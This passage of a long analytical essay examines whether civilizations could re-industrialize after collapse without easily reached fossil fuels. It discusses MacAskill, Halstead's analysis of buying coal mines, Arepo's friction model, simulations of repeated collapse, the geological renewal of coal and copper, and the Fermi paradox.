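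Some readers thought Rodriguez's estimates of recovery time were much too long. One guessed that hunter-gatherers could rebuild industry in about 200 years, taking 100 to reach something like ancient Athens and 100 more to copy the machines they found in ruins and diagrams. This reader argued that invention was the slow part of history, and survivors would already know what to aim for. That may well be right, but it changes τ, the recovery time, rather than q, and a shorter wait adds little to a chance of recovery that was already 97% or more.

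By the time she published, Rodriguez had become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. This challenges the most secure assumption in her model, that the return of farming is nearly automatic. If people could not farm well enough to support towns until the planet cooled, τ might exceed 100,000 years, and the chance of recovery would then fall below 90% even at the lower extinction rate.

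Burning fossil fuels also warms the climate as it depletes them. Estimates of how much carbon people could recover from the remaining fossil fuels run from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes, much less than the 5 or even 10 trillion that some climate studies assumed. If people burned all of it, the most likely warming would be about 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C. The world that best fits Hoyle's first step would therefore also be very hard to farm in. Policies in place in 2022 implied much less warming, about 2.7°C.

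### MacAskill's case for leaving coal in the ground

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who advised Rodriguez on the wider project, wrote about the problem for a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He expects humanity to recover from most collapses, but worries about recovery if people have already burned the easily reached fossil fuels. He therefore supports decarbonization both to protect the climate and to leave coal for survivors who would have to industrialize again. On Twitter that August, MacAskill (2022) worded the exception as "unless we've used up all fossil fuels" and cited Dartnell's conclusion that rebuilding without them would be difficult.

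MacAskill's claim is weaker than Hoyle's, because it concerns the probability of rebuilding and does not say that rebuilding would be impossible. It also draws on a small body of work. He knew of only one other detailed treatment of recovery, Dartnell's essay. Rodriguez, whom Dartnell supervised, took much of her account of tools and fuels from Dartnell's book.

Some critics find it absurd to defend decarbonization by appealing to the needs of people after a catastrophe that would have killed billions. This argument doesn't conflict with the climate case for decarbonization, which those critics can still accept.

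MacAskill thinks decarbonization could stall because international cooperation breaks down or because technology stagnates, and he puts each risk at about one in three. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, makes the more useful criticism that MacAskill treats these risks as independent when they are almost certainly linked. A world war would end cooperation on climate, and MacAskill reports a 23% chance of one by 2050.

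The link between stalled decarbonization and collapse matters most for recovery. The war that ended cooperation could also be the disaster that people had to recover from, and it would then come while coal use was still high. But a war by 2050 would leave most of today's coal in the ground, so the dangerous case is a long period of hostility and coal burning that ends in collapse a century or more from now.

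### Buying a coal mine

At the Effective Altruism Global conference, MacAskill suggested that donors could buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground. John Halstead spent about 50 hours on the idea and consulted more than ten experts for *Should we buy coal mines?* (2022). He concluded that donors could do more good elsewhere, though he called his write-up quick and said he was "more than 75% sure" of its central claims.

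A mine's asking price is a small part of the cost. One American mine was on sale for $7.8 million, but a buyer would also have to restore the land, at about $10,000 an acre, and compensate the coal's owner for lost royalties on each tonne. Halstead estimated the total at more than $100 million for that mine, over $500 million for a mine among the thirty largest in the United States, and more than $6 billion for North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest.

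Many owners could not legally sell to such a buyer anyway. Between 33% and 40% of American coal lies on federal land, where a company that fails to mine loses its lease. Australian states own all the coal there and choose who may mine it, and Halstead thought they were very unlikely to choose an environmentalist. Germany's government had excluded Greenpeace, without explanation, from bidding for a mine.

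He also doubted that a purchase would change much. American coal output had been falling for over a decade, so a donor might pay to protect coal that nobody was going to dig up. Buying an Australian mine would make more difference because customers in Asia still wanted its coal, but that demand would also make politicians fight harder to keep it open.

A reader who seemed to know the industry objected that Halstead had priced the wrong mines, because deposits that are unprofitable today cost only $10 million to $100 million per billion tonnes and undeveloped sites need no restoration. Halstead replied that such coal would probably stay in the ground even if nobody bought it. This reply is even stronger if the aim is to help survivors, since companies already leave the thin surface seams alone. The shallow coal that needs protection lies in the thick seams where the big surface mines are,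 and it is more expensive to buy.

Halstead had judged the plan mainly as climate policy. In a reply to his post, another forum user estimated its value for recovery in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe. The user started from a 2% risk of collapse and a 5% chance that industry never recovers from one, which multiply to a risk of 0.1%, or 1,000 microdooms. The 5% is a guess at q, in the terms used above.

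The user then assumed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground would remove 5% of this risk, or 50 microdooms, and that only 5% of minable coal would otherwise remain. Saving another 1% of all fossil fuel would increase what was left by a fifth and avert 10 microdooms, while saving 1% of the coal alone would avert 5. If the world's coal reserves are worth $25 trillion and other mines replace half of any cut, saving that 1% of coal would cost $500 billion, averting 0.01 microdooms per billion dollars.

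Clean-energy research came out far ahead. The user guessed that spending an extra $50 billion a year would end fossil fuel use one year sooner for each year of spending, leaving about 1% more fuel in the ground. That is 0.2 microdooms per billion dollars, or 2 if donors chose projects ten times better than average. The user concluded that buying mines was "robustly a bad idea".

Nearly every input is a guess, but the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the individual numbers. Both methods help survivors by leaving fuel in the ground, so the 2%, the 5% and the value of each tonne saved cancel out. Someone who thinks coal is a hundred times more important for recovery should still prefer research by the same factor of 200. The result would reverse only if buying coal were much cheaper than the estimate assumes, or research much less effective.

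If 20% of minable coal remained, rather than the assumed 5%, saving another 1% would avert only about a quarter as much risk, and both methods would look worse. Another participant thought in 2022 that coal was already in structural decline worldwide. World output in 2024 suggests otherwise, although the American industry has shrunk much as Halstead expected.

### Storing coal above ground

*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes*, a May 2022 post on the blog Cold Button Issues, proposed that the American government buy mined coal and store it, as it does with oil. At 2020 prices, a year's national output would have cost about $17 billion at the mine, before transport and storage. The plan would keep miners in work, which might make it easier to pass than a law closing mines. Survivors would also find it easier to shovel coal from a pile than to restart mining,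 which now depends on heavy machinery.

A year's output was about 490 million tonnes, enough to supply Britain for roughly thirty years at the rate it mined coal in 1800. A stockpile that would hardly matter to a modern economy could be very large for a recovering one, at least for people living near it. They could also reach it without pumps.

One reader pointed out that government buying would raise the price of coal and lead companies to mine more of it overall. Some of the stockpile would then come from seams that would otherwise have been left intact. Over long periods, storage is a bigger problem, because coal in the open air slowly oxidizes, loses heating value and can catch fire by itself, while coal in an undisturbed seam keeps for millions of years. A reserve would suit survivors who rebuilt within a few decades, but they are also the most likely to have kept the books, machines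 and skills to manage without it.

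## Repeated collapses, other species and other planets: the models of 2025 and 2026

Rodriguez estimated the chance of a single recovery. But people who regained modern technology would also regain modern weapons, and they might collapse again with even less fuel and ore to rebuild from. In October 2025, a writer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Arepo took up this problem in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*. Hoyle considered recovery impossible, whereas Arepo (2025) treats it as possible after any number of collapses but less likely each time.

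### Arepo's model

The model covers the time of perils, the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet become secure. Humanity's began in 1945 with the first nuclear bombs, and Arepo treats it as over once people can settle other stars. If r is the yearly risk of collapse and N the number of years the period lasts, the chance of getting through it is

P = (1 − r)^N

Each collapse leaves poorer resources, which slow the next civilization's technological development by a factor that Arepo calls friction, f. The kth civilization's chance is therefore

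P = (1 − r)^(N·f^(k−1))

Suppose that r is 0.1% and N is 120 years. Humanity has already survived 80 of those years, so its chance of surviving the other 40 is 0.999^40, or 96%. A successor with a friction of 4 would need 480 years and have a 62% chance, and one with a friction of 16 would need 1,920 years and have a 15% chance. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* divides the fall from 96% to 15% by the full 96% that extinction would eliminate. By this measure, such a collapse is about 0.84 times as bad as extinction for someone who cares only about reaching the stars.

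Depletion causes only part of this fall. A successor that developed as fast as we did (f = 1) would have an 89% chance, because it would have to survive all 120 years and not just the last 40.

Arepo admits that the inputs are rough. The 120 years is double Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed to build a Mars colony. The 0.1% is the sum of fairly optimistic published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. A pessimistic alternative of 1.6%, which draws on the near misses of the Cold War, cuts our own chance to 52% and a successor's to 6%, even with a friction of only 1.4.

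Friction is the least certain input. Arepo thinks it is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude, and chose values loosely inspired by how much energy different sources return per unit spent on them. A friction of 1.4 might describe successors who could rely on nuclear power or had plenty of wreckage to use, while 16 might describe those who got most of their energy from solar panels no better than today's or who faced several shortages at once.

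Some of the essay's tables don't follow from its formula. At a friction of 1.4 (the square root of 2), Arepo equates the fourth civilization with the second at a friction of 4, and the fifth with the second at 16. If friction stays at 1.4, the multiplier reaches 4 only at the fifth civilization and 16 only at the ninth. Squaring the multiplier at each collapse (1.4, 2, 4, 16) reproduces Arepo's figures. Arepo correctly equates the third civilization at a friction of 4 with the second at 16.

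| Civilization, at f = 1.4 | Multiplier from the formula | Chance | Multiplier in Arepo's tables | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.4 | 84% | 1.4 | 84% |
| 4th | 2.8 | 71% | 4 | 62% |
| 5th | 4 | 62% | 16 | 15% |
| 9th | 16 | 15% | not given | not given |

The error makes mild friction look much more damaging than it is. The tables also give each civilization's chance separately, without counting the successors that a failed one may have. If recovery always follows collapse, the chance that some later civilization gets through is 67% at a friction of 4, slightly better than the 62% for the next civilization alone. At a friction of 1.4 it is over 99%, but it falls to about 9% if the yearly risk is 1.6%.

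### Does scarcity still matter after recovery?

Arepo illustrates the argument with a people who live on the apples of a very tall tree. After each collapse, they have lost their long ladders and the low apples are gone. With a friction of 2, the first civilization strips the lowest 100 metres of the tree, the second strips it up to 300 metres and the third up to 700.

Michael Dickens, a reader, objected that the apple parable is about recovery, since people can reach the high apples again once they have rebuilt the ladders. Arepo called this a good point. The objection is serious because the model applies friction only after recovery, which Arepo defines as regaining the technology to destroy oneself. A society with the technology of 1945 could mine deep coal, so fuel scarcity might delay a society for thousands of years before it reaches that level but only slightly afterwards. The earlier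 delay is much less dangerous, since people without modern weapons face mainly natural risks.

Arepo quotes MacAskill's estimates, which concern that earlier stage. In the notes to his book, MacAskill put the chance of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources, and below 90% if people had used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Arepo complains that writers on collapse usually stop at that stage and assume that the hard part is over.

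The model also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same however slowly technology advances. But slower progress would delay new weapons as well as new defences. If the yearly risk fell in proportion as friction rose, the two effects would cancel, and a successor's chance would stay near 89% at any friction. Some dangers, such as the accidental launch of existing missiles, build up with time, so the yearly risk probably falls as friction rises, but less than proportionally.

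Arepo answers three other objections. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have informally raised one of them, that salvage could make rebuilding at least as easy for successors as building was for us. Arepo replies that the benefit comes only once, while depletion continues, and that corrosion and recycling losses would use up most of the salvage within a few centuries. This is a good answer for a third or fourth civilization but a weaker one for the second, which would inherit the most scrap and, if friction is high, have the only realistic chance of rebuilding.

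Another objection is that advanced AI will soon make the question moot. Arepo agrees only if human-level AI arrives within little more than a decade, kills everyone if it goes wrong, and solves every other problem if it goes right. An AI that merely set off a nuclear war would leave survivors who had to rebuild.

The last objection is that risk and friction may be too low to matter. Arepo replies that nobody should assume they are low without much better evidence, but the same could be said of assuming they are high. At a yearly risk of 0.1% and a friction of 1.4, a collapse is only 12% as bad as extinction by Arepo's measure. The essay's advice to treat lesser catastrophes as almost as urgent as extinction therefore depends on values of risk and friction that nobody has measured.

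### A thousand simulated years

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated civilizations that could collapse and recover repeatedly. They used ten scenarios for humanity's future, with names such as "Golden Age" and "Big Brother is Watching", and ran each one 200 times over 1,000 simulated years, varying most of the inputs slightly between runs.

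Each civilization starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year while its technology improves at a steady rate. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a set period. When it becomes active again, it has a fixed share of its original stock, called the recovery fraction.

The "Ouroboros" scenario has no random disasters, so its average course is easy to work out. The civilization starts with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so it collapses after about 615 years. It lies dormant for 70 years, then restarts with 35% of its original stock, or 280 units, which last about 215 years. A second collapse follows around year 901, and a second recovery around year 971. The civilization is active for about 860 of the 1,000 years, or 86%, close to the simulation's average of 87%. Technology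 starts at 1, reaches 1.92 before the first collapse and ends up at 0.89 after the second.

Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. In six of those seven, changing the recovery fraction or the yearly depletion rate affected the results most. The exception was "Sword of Damocles", where a disaster has a 0.5% chance of striking each year and matters more than resources. Two scenarios could not collapse because Blanco and colleagues gave them no depletion and no disasters.

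Hoyle's claim amounts to a recovery fraction of zero. Ouroboros would then be active for 615 years and never again. If S is the original stock, u the amount used each year, d the length of the dormant period and ρ the recovery fraction, the long-run share of time that a civilization without random disasters spends active is

A = (ρS/u) / (ρS/u + d)

For Ouroboros, this gives 75% at a recovery fraction of 0.35, 47% at 0.10 and 0% at zero. Blanco and colleagues tested values from 0.10 to 0.80, so every civilization they simulated could recover. Their results depend heavily on the recovery fraction, but their simulations can't determine what it would be.

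Blanco and colleagues write that the values they assigned for collapse and recovery are "not based on empirical observation", and some are odd. "Living with the Land", which they describe as a low-impact society, uses up its resources faster than any other scenario and is active only 38% of the time, the lowest share of the ten. In the model, technology has no effect on how fast a civilization uses resources or recovers, so the amount of technology that survives a collapse makes almost no difference. They suggest that manuals and seed banks would raise the recovery fraction, but that one number would then represent both books and coal, which Hoyle's critics need to keep separate.

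The simulation also restores the same share of the original stock after every collapse, so Ouroboros uses about 1,120 units in 1,000 years from a stock of 800. Forests and soils might recover like that in 70 years, but coal would not. In Arepo's model, by contrast, each collapse leaves the next civilization worse off than the one before. Neither model includes the formation of new fuel or ore, because hardly any forms over centuries. Hoyle, however, was writing about another species, which could have millions of years for new deposits to form.

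### What another species would find

Erosion would expose old coal seams, so a successor species would not have to wait for new coal to form. *The roles of surface processes in porphyry copper deposit preservation* (Hadler Boggiani, Salles and colleagues, 2025) cites an average erosion rate of about 63 metres per million years for the world's land. At that rate, the top 50 metres of ground, roughly the depth people can mine with hand tools, would wear away in about 800,000 years. The rock down to the floor of a 300-metre open pit would be gone in under five million years.

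Mountains erode much faster than average, while many coal basins lie in flat country or are still sinking. But a new species would need shallow coal in only a few places, and people have left most of the world's coal in the ground. If another toolmaker took six or seven million years to evolve, about the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated, it could probably find fresh outcrops and would then not need coal-powered pumps to reach coal.

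New coal would probably form too, though much more slowly. Stanford News' *Stanford scientists discover how Pangea helped make coal* (2016) reports a study by Matthew Nelsen, Kevin Boyce and colleagues on the great coal beds of the Carboniferous period, about 360 to 300 million years ago. The researchers attributed the coal to wet tropical swamps beside rising mountains, where deep basins gave dead plants somewhere to pile up. Boyce said the tropics are still wet, but "we don't have a hole to fill". The researchers rejected a popular theory that the beds built up because no fungus could yet digest wood, which would mean that nothing like them could form again. Many of the plants in the beds contained little lignin, the tough material that the fungi supposedly couldn't break down.

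Bao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying climate conditions for the formation of coals and evaporites*, still think that fungi contributed to a later decline in tropical coal. But their records show coal forming from 410 million years ago to the present, except for a gap after the mass extinction 252 million years ago. After that gap, it formed mostly in cooler regions. *Coal's formation is a window on an ancient world*, in The Conversation, notes that large deposits also formed in the age of the dinosaurs and between 66 and 30 million years ago. Wyoming's thick seams date from the later of these periods, long after wood-eating fungi appeared.

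Metal ores renew more slowly. *Quantifying Earth's copper* (2008) describes a model by the geologists Stephen Kesler and Bruce Wilkinson, who found that people use about 18,000 times as much copper each year as the Earth adds to new deposits. At that ratio, replacing a century's use would take about 1.8 million years. New deposits would also start out of reach. Hadler Boggiani and colleagues write that the main type, porphyry copper, typically forms two to five kilometres down, and calculate that erosion brings it towards the surface at an average of 10 to 100 metres per million years. At those rates, a deposit two kilometres down would take 20 to 200 million years to emerge.

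As with coal, though, a new species could use older deposits. Kesler and Wilkinson estimated that more than 125,000 copper deposits have formed over Earth's history, that erosion has destroyed over two thirds of them, and that 574 are now known at or near the surface. Up to about 40,000 therefore remain, nearly all of them buried, and erosion will expose some of these. Weathering often enriches copper deposits near the surface, according to *Global constraints on exhumation rates during porphyry copper formation and supergene enrichment*. The parts that hand miners would reach first could therefore be the richest.

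Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether an industrial species could have lived on Earth long before humans. They named the idea after intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They note that Earth has had enough fossil carbon for an industry like ours since the Carboniferous, and that we would be unlikely to find direct evidence of a civilization more than about four million years old. They still strongly doubt that one existed.

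*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) repeats the four-million-year limit and suggests looking for traces of ancient mines. The coal that early miners found at the surface suggests that nobody had stripped those seams within the previous million years or so, but it can't rule out earlier mining, because erosion would have exposed more coal since then.

Schmidt and Frank also describe how one industrial civilization might supply fuel to another. Sudden releases of carbon in the distant past often led to a loss of oxygen in the oceans, and huge amounts of dead organic matter then sank and stayed buried. Some of it became oil and gas. If burning fossil fuels had the same effect, new deposits could be available tens of millions of years later. But oil deep under the seabed would be little use to a species with only simple tools, so coal that has returned to the surface is a more promising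 source.

Hoyle's claim about other species is therefore wrong as an argument about fuel and ore, unless the new species appears very soon. He could still be right, for a biological reason, that no other species will take over. Complex animals have lived on land for about 400 million years and, as far as anyone knows, only one species has built an industry. Arepo puts the Earth's remaining habitable time at about 600 million years, which is long enough for fuel and ore deposits to form again many times but perhaps not for another toolmaking species to evolve.

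### Other planets and the silence of the sky

Hoyle applied the argument to every planetary system, but planets probably differ in how many chances they offer. According to *Nitrogen Dioxide Pollution as a Signature of Extraterrestrial Technology* (2021), nearly all burnable organic matter comes directly or indirectly from photosynthesis that releases oxygen, so a planet without oxygen would have little fossil fuel. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023) adds that fire needs oxygen, and that metalworking and brickmaking on Earth have relied on fire. If industry has to begin with burning coal, some inhabited planets offer no chance, while others with active geology may offer several.

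Other planets may also offer ways round the requirement. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* mentions focused starlight, underground heat and natural nuclear reactions as conceivable heat sources for a primitive species. These are speculative, but they matter because Hoyle's claim allows no exceptions.

Hoyle's argument might seem to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in such a large and old galaxy. The Drake equation, the usual starting point, estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying several factors, including the fraction of planets with intelligent life that go on to produce detectable technology. Schmidt and Frank point out that this "fraction" could be greater than one if civilizations arise repeatedly on the same planet, but Hoyle's argument limits it to at most one.

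That limit does little to explain the silence. If each civilization has a chance s of becoming secure, a planet that gets n independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

P = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is at most n times s. With a 10% chance each time, five attempts give a planet a 41% chance, so allowing only one attempt would cut the number of successful planets by a factor of about four. A galaxy with a million such planets would still have 100,000 successes. For us to detect no other civilizations, almost every first attempt would have to fail, and whatever made them fail would be the main explanation.

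Blanco and colleagues propose that civilizations may be common but inactive much of the time. In their simulation, however, the least active civilization is active for 38% of the 1,000 years, which reduces the number detectable at any moment by a factor of only 2.6. Much longer inactive periods, or collapses without recovery, could reduce it far more, but the simulation included neither.

Other researchers blame resources more directly. *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020) suggests that very few civilizations can spread through their own planetary system before they exhaust their resources and collapse. Chaisson (2014), in *Internalizing Null Extraterrestrial "Signals"*, argues that civilizations that quickly switch to their own star's energy probably survive and the rest don't. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) points out that no civilization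 can keep increasing its use of a planet's resources exponentially, and that a global collapse would prevent it from colonizing the galaxy.

All of these explanations allow a civilization to fail for lack of resources, but none rules out a later civilization on the same planet. The silence may also have a simpler cause, which is that life is extremely rare. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) calls this "certainly the simplest explanation". If so, the silence is no evidence about what happens after a collapse.
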